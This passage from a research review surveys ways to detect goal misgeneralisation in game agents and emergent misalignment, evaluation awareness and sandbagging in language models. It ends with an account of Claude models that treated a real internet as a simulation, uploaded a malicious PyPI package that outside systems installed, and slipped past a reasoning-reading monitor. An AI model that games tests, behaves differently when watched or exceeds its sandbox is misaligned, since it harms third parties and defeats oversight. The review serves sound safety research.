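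The action scores therefore fail the fourth condition. The Deep SVDD score on activations isn't late, but it doesn't respond to the coin, so it must fail at least one of the first three conditions. The comparison with random requests can't show which.

### Does the agent represent the coin?

To find out how much better a help policy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two directly on levels with moved coins, which an operator normally couldn't do. At each step, each policy chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One policy received the raw image, and the other received the weak agent's penultimate-layer activations. Both did far better than the other methods and beat the expert playing alone.

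The image-based policy asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The activation-based policy asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This policy tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could guide the jump.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the first condition fails, and no detector could have worked on this agent. But the evidence doesn't fully support their inference, for several reasons.

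The help policy learned to earn reward, not to find coins. If asking near ledges already worked well, training would have done little to make it extract faint information about the coin. The ledge explanation also doesn't fit the figures well. Trinh and colleagues report that the coin was often on a ledge, so we would expect more requests with the coin present, but the figures show fewer.

They also examined only the penultimate layer, which is close to the choice of action. The network may have discarded information about the coin by that point, even if earlier layers represented it. They did not train a probe to look for the coin, and the result comes from one game and one training algorithm.

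The coin seems to affect such agents a little. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than estimated, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding RL Vision*, which examines another CoinRun network. They grouped the channels in the third of its five convolutional layers into a few features and looked at which parts of the game activated each one. One feature responded to coins, but in one frame a curved yellow-brown shape in the background also activated it, and the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98%. Interpretable features were much harder to find in the other layers, which is another reason not to rely on the penultimate layer.

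However, the shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall. The feature may respond only to a coin in its usual place, in which case it might stay inactive when the coin is elsewhere. Having a coin feature also doesn't make an agent pursue coins, since this network runs past a moved coin unless it bumps into it. The network also differs from the agent that Trinh and colleagues studied, because Hilton and colleagues used an older version of CoinRun and trained for around 2 billion steps.

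Researchers could use probes to find which layers of the agent's network carry information about the coin. They could take frames with a coin in the middle of the level, make copies with the coin erased, and train a probe at each layer to tell the originals from the copies. They would need to repeat this on an untrained network, because early layers pass on much of the image whether or not training has made them sensitive to coins. If the coin were readable in the middle layers but not the penultimate one, a detector could read the middle layers instead.

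### A maze network that tracks its target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. They found a clear representation of the cheese in the agent's network. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

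A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the strongest activations moved with the cheese, even to places where it had never been in training.

Mini and colleagues then tested whether these channels affect behaviour. They copied the channels' activations from one maze into a run on another, much like the interchange interventions on language models. They looked at the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The swap changed that move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

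Editing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

This network meets the first condition and probably the fourth, because the mouse sees the whole maze from its first move. It may also meet the second, since a strong activation far from the corner should have been rare in training. Mini and colleagues did not build an alarm, so these are inferences from what the channels do.

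The third condition is the difficult one. In 5,239 runs where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. An alarm that went off whenever the cheese was outside its usual area would be unnecessary in most mazes, because the network often handles the new position correctly.

The layout of the maze predicts the outcome better. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the cheese to the point where the routes split. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time. This method uses no activations, so an internal signal would have to predict more accurately to justify the extra access.

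The maze network doesn't refute the inference about CoinRun, because its cheese moved around within the 5 × 5 block during training, whereas the coin was always beside the wall. Maze networks trained with the cheese fixed in the corner square, or within a 2 × 2 block, are closer to the CoinRun case. Those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top right of the maze, and Mini and colleagues left them out of their comparison of networks.

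Searching those networks for cheese-tracking channels could show that a network can represent a target it ignores, and a detector might be able to use that representation. If the networks have no such channels, it becomes more likely that the CoinRun agent has no representation of a moved coin.

Hilton and colleagues offer a reason to expect the second result. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that a network tends to form interpretable features only for things that vary enough in training. They judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in CoinRun networks trained on 100 levels, and 84% in those trained on 100,000. They made these judgements subjectively, and they call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

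Agents learn wrong goals when training never separates the target from something that accompanies it. If the hypothesis is right, these are also the cases in which the network is least likely to form a separate feature for the target, which would make the failure harder to detect from the network's internals.

### When to hand over control in other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the CoinRun work to a benchmark of 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. At each step, a "novice" agent either acts or hands control to an expert. The score is the reward earned minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

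An operator has to choose the alarm threshold without access to the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated this situation by training a weakened copy of the novice on only a few tasks and having the original novice act as the expert. They then chose the threshold that gave the best results on the training tasks.

Random requests again did well, outperforming more sophisticated methods in several environments. None of the 23 methods tested was best in more than three environments. Scores based on the novice's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

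Danesh and colleagues also trained help policies directly on the benchmark's new tasks. Policies that received the raw observation beat those that received only the novice's internal information in 15 of 19 environments. The researchers conclude that agents trained only to act alone don't acquire useful uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

These results are better evidence about agents that lose competence than about agents that pursue the wrong goal. In the benchmark's version of CoinRun, for example, the new levels differ in difficulty. A struggling agent is more likely to be uncertain than one confidently running past a coin, so this shift should be easier to detect from internal signals.

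Part of the problem may be that most methods decide when to ask the expert for help by comparing one score with one threshold. Policies that learned a more complex rule on the new tasks did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. Detectors might therefore improve if they combined several signals over time. However, those policies had practised with the expert on the new tasks, which an operator's detector could not do.

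### Forecasting the goal before deployment

An operator could avoid the problem of timing by finding out what an agent will pursue before it meets a new level. The operator can read this directly from a sufficiently simple policy, but not from a large neural network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree to control an agent. One agent trained in a grid world where the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree's rules were enough for that layout, but a reader could tell that they did not make the agent seek the target. When the experimenters moved the target or the lava, the agent got stuck, which is closer to a loss of competence than to skilful pursuit of a wrong goal.

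Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predict an agent's goals without looking inside it. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

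The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs they had held back. Their predictions were correct for 89.7% of these pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

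Their forecasting method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers, w, instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has, such as "red" or "cross", and a 0 for the rest. The object's value to the agent is

V = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S records how strongly training acts on each feature and how much value spills over from one feature to another. The odds of choosing object A over object B are exp(V_A − V_B).

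The method then simulates training on these ten numbers. In the simplest case, with no other object in the maze, training raises the target's value to a fixed level, 1/τ, by the shortest route:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Suppose shapes have a strength of 2 in S, colours have a strength of 1, there is no spillover, and 1/τ is 5. An agent that starts from zero and trains on red crosses ends up valuing "cross" at 4 and "red" at 1. It will therefore choose a black cross (4) over a red ring (1) with odds of about 20 to 1.

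If the same agent is then trained on black crosses, training has to add only 1, because a black cross is already worth 4. "Cross" rises to 4.8 and "black" to 0.2, while "red" stays at 1. A red cross is then worth 5.8 and a black cross only 5, so the method predicts that the agent will prefer red crosses even though it most recently trained on black ones. The existing value of "cross" also limits "black" to 0.2, whereas "black" would have reached 1 in an agent trained on black crosses from the start. Brown and Young observed both effects in real agents.

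The method uses 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted choices better than the four simplified or altered versions that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains little of the variation.

This is a serious alternative to reading internals. It needs no activations and gives a forecast before the agent enters a new maze. It also carried over to new kinds of training. For the bracket-string models, by contrast, the accuracy of forecasts from training settings fell close to chance on unfamiliar combinations of settings.

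The method requires training many similar agents, recording their choices, and listing the features that might matter. The ten numbers in this version describe only shapes and colours, so they cannot represent the goal of running to the right, which the CoinRun agent learned. Brown and Young tested one type of network in one kind of maze.

They also trained each agent with a single random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it sees. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change which goal an agent learns. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the seed, then gave them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line and others the gem.

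The likely reason is that the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would also respond strongly to a green line, while one that used the red channel would not.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A forecast based on training history that ignores the random seed would be the same for all 512. Examining each network might reveal the exception before deployment, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek identified it from its choices after testing every agent on thousands of levels.

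## Language models: internal changes that appear before behaviour changes

Researchers have come closer to an early warning with language models than with game-playing agents. In three fine-tuning experiments, one internal feature of GPT-4o rose while the main test of the model's answers still showed no problem. But the feature measures how training has changed a model, and these experiments don't show whether a finished model would react to an unfamiliar situation.

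The closest evidence on that question comes from attempts to detect whether a model treats its situation as a test or as real. Probes for this often respond to the prompt's format, and the best methods have been only moderately accurate when the model doesn't mention being tested.

### Finding the toxic persona feature

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow domain gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

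To find out what fine-tuning had changed, they compared the model's SAE features before and after:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that exists before any chat training.
2. Run the original chat model and the fine-tuned one on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and record each feature's average strength.
3. Keep the 1,000 features whose average rose most.
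4. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations and check whether its answers become malicious. Subtract the direction from misaligned models and check whether they recover.
5. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

Ten features passed the fourth step. The one with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

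Fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the model's loss by strengthening this feature. When the researchers added the feature's direction to the original model, the loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. The effect may spread to other topics because a character who gives bad advice about cars would presumably also give bad advice about money.

### How early the warning came

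Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, with 6,000 examples in each mixture. They also trained a version on code that cheats, for instance by editing or skipping the tests it is supposed to pass.

| Bad examples | Toxic persona feature | Main misalignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Rose with 5% bad data | Mild misalignment with 75% |
| Bad health advice | Rose with 5% bad data | Mild misalignment with 25% |
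| Code that cheats on tests | Higher than in a version trained on honest code | 0% |

These are the only three reported cases in which the feature rose while the main test read zero. In the first two, each mixture produced a separate model, and nobody observed the 5% model becoming misaligned later. Models trained on more of the same data were misaligned, so the feature's rise is better evidence about the training data than about what the 5% model will do.

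How early the warning came also depends on the behavioural test used for comparison. As the share of insecure code grew, the score on a test for vulnerabilities in the model's own code rose above its baseline before broad misalignment appeared. The model trained to cheat scored 0% on the main test but did worse on three others. For example, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. A wider set of behavioural tests would have caught this case without access to activations.

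The false-alarm rate is unknown. The feature perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined, but they had selected it by studying those misaligned models. Even if a new test on 30 harmless fine-tunes produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

The feature barely rose when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text and code written by people, even though some of the resulting models gave malicious answers among many incoherent ones. They think these malicious answers are a different effect from emergent misalignment. If so, a low reading doesn't rule out other kinds of misbehaviour.

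A high reading can be ambiguous too. Training a misaligned model on good health advice lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%, but the feature's activation stayed above its original level. That could be a false alarm or a sign that some of the misaligned tendency remained.

Wang and colleagues partly tested whether someone could find the feature without already knowing about the misalignment. They ranked features on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, without using the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features also made the top 100. A researcher could read 100 feature descriptions in an afternoon, but working out which ones matter would be harder, because the steering test needs a measure of the bad behaviour. The ranking also averaged over nine bad datasets, while an operator would usually have one dataset of unknown quality.

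### Before fine-tuning and in other models

The toxic persona direction must have existed before the bad fine-tuning, since the SAE learned it from the base model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, by a different method. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations on that response therefore came from the description.

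Nadaf extracted four directions from these differences in each of four subject areas. About half of the structure was shared across areas (an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected for random directions). Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have stayed aligned partly because it learned so little.

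In the same paper, Nadaf looked for a warning at the first step of training by calculating how far the first update would shift probability from an aligned answer towards a misaligned one. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the calculated shift was larger for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material. Across the groups, the calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts produced over 375 steps of training.

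The first-step reading would still make a poor alarm. It was higher for harmless chat data (0.0233) than for insecure code (0.0192). After training, a judge model rated the answers of models trained on teaching material as misaligned 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on insecure code, the reverse of what the first-step readings suggested.

The general pattern holds across model families. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared versions of four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families fine-tuned on good and bad advice. In all four, training on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and safety. One feature in Gemma 3 27B resembled the toxic persona feature, and adding it to an aligned model made 62% of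 answers misaligned.

But researchers have to find the relevant features again in each model, and they can't identify them by the size of the increase. Most of the 200 features that increased most had nothing to do with alignment, and a feature's rank didn't correlate with its effect on behaviour. Vetter and colleagues read the features' descriptions and picked about 30 plausible candidates per model, but only a fifth of these caused misalignment. The comparison used models that were already misaligned, so it doesn't show whether the features increase before the models' answers change.

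Harmless fine-tuning can also change this kind of measure substantially. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that misaligned models partly lose the ability to keep different characters distinct. They had models play 100 characters and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% in the original GPT-4o to 73% after training on insecure code, but it also rose to 48% after training on secure code. In Qwen3-235B, the one model whose activations they examined, activations for different characters varied along fewer directions in the version trained on insecure code than in the original or the version trained on secure code.

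A developer could use comparisons like these to check an update before releasing it. But the comparisons require two versions of a model, and an operator usually needs to know whether one fixed model has received input unlike its training data. The toxic persona feature can score a single input, and it separated jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96. However, it detects a type of content, which may be well represented in the model's training data.

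### Probes for awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass safety checks and then misbehave after release. Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can detect a test without writing such remarks.

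*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When testers asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

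Probes might detect that a model recognises it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using six datasets. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 on a set of prompts labelled as testing or deployment, compared with 0.58 for prompt length alone. The probe figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best of 80 layers for each probe.

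They then applied one of the better probes to four sets of prompts designed to test for deception. It classified all the prompts in an insider-trading test as test-like, but only 37% of the prompts in a set of short, more realistic scenarios. It also gave test-like readings to maths questions from real users.

Later work found similar signals in other models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signal grows predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models, and the best probe for each had an AUROC above 0.7, although more than 93.9% of the models' responses did not express any awareness of being evaluated. The probes became more accurate after the models were trained to follow instructions.

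None of this shows that the models recognised the tests. The prompts were labelled by source, and test questions tend to look different from users' requests, so a probe could tell them apart by format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated source from format by rewriting real users' requests as benchmark questions, such as multiple choice, and by finding test material written as casual conversation. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

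| Prompts | Usual training | Training with mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise only the format. Mixing the formats in training largely fixed the errors, but this doesn't show that the second probe detects awareness. Devbunova trained and tested that probe on prompts from the same four sources, and all the casual tests came from a single collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test. An operator who relied on either probe would conclude that the model took those prompts for real requests.

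Steering experiments raise a similar doubt about SAE features. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to deliberately do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. If the model holds back because it recognises a test, adjusting features related to test awareness should restore its performance. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 22%. Adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%.

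### A model that marks when it recognises a test

To test these methods properly, researchers need to know which prompts a model has recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues built a model that provides this information by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a family of AI models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues then trained the model not to mention tests or the symbol in its written reasoning.

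The symbol mostly worked as intended. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions. Telling the model that it was being tested raised the symbol's rate of appearance on HarmBench's harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%. Telling it that it wasn't being tested lowered the rate below 1% on every dataset checked.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. They used three kinds of tool, all built from the original Qwen model, so none had any information about what the symbol meant:

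- Linear probes, most of them trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test.
- The Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation is pushing the model towards. The score compared words about testing with words about deployment.
- Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, here whether the model believed it was in a test.

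The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No tool worked on all four sets, and on Triggers all three were close to chance. The good results on BBH are weak evidence, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Choosing the best of ten probes and 22 versions of the lens after seeing the results also inflates the medians. Four probes trained the usual way, on prompts that contrast testing with deployment, had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56.

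One of those four probes predicted the symbol on WildChat no better than chance, but its direction could still control the symbol. Adding the direction to the activations raised the symbol's rate there from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%. In the judgments about code, too, a probe's direction could influence answers that the probe did not reliably predict.

The symbol may also be too narrow a label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had written that something looked like an exam question. It was slightly less likely to appear where the original model had written that someone might be testing its intentions, which is the kind of awareness that matters most for safety tests. A probe that detected this kind of awareness would look inaccurate when scored against the symbol.

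### When a real system looked like a simulation

The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, has already done harm. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

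Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. To test whether it could have recognised a real system from the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the evidence as a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence that way for about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for an unreleased research model involved in another incident, at 66% against 31%, over a period when it was actively testing whether the internet was real.

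The model was capable of recognising this distribution shift. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have biased its models towards concluding they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs of doubt in the activations. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In sentences of reasoning that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly on this measure at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a written description, which can be wrong. The model explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the descriptions contained a signal that the situation was real. For example, one described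 a "simulated" payment page as real.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive and only weakly suggestive of unspoken doubt. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and there is no control for the 19% showing how often such descriptions appear when a model has no reason for doubt. The descriptions also suggested that the model was making excuses in 4% of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions. But Anthropic says the tool may simply have described the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

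The analysis came after the incidents, so it doesn't show that either tool could have raised an alarm in time. Even a clear reading of the model's belief might not have predicted its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

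Monitors that read the transcript had mixed results when Anthropic tested them on the same incident. One that read the model's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning included claims that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three incidents it tested, including many before the models reached the internet. They would also flag a legitimate hacking exercise, so Anthropic doesn't run them during such tests.
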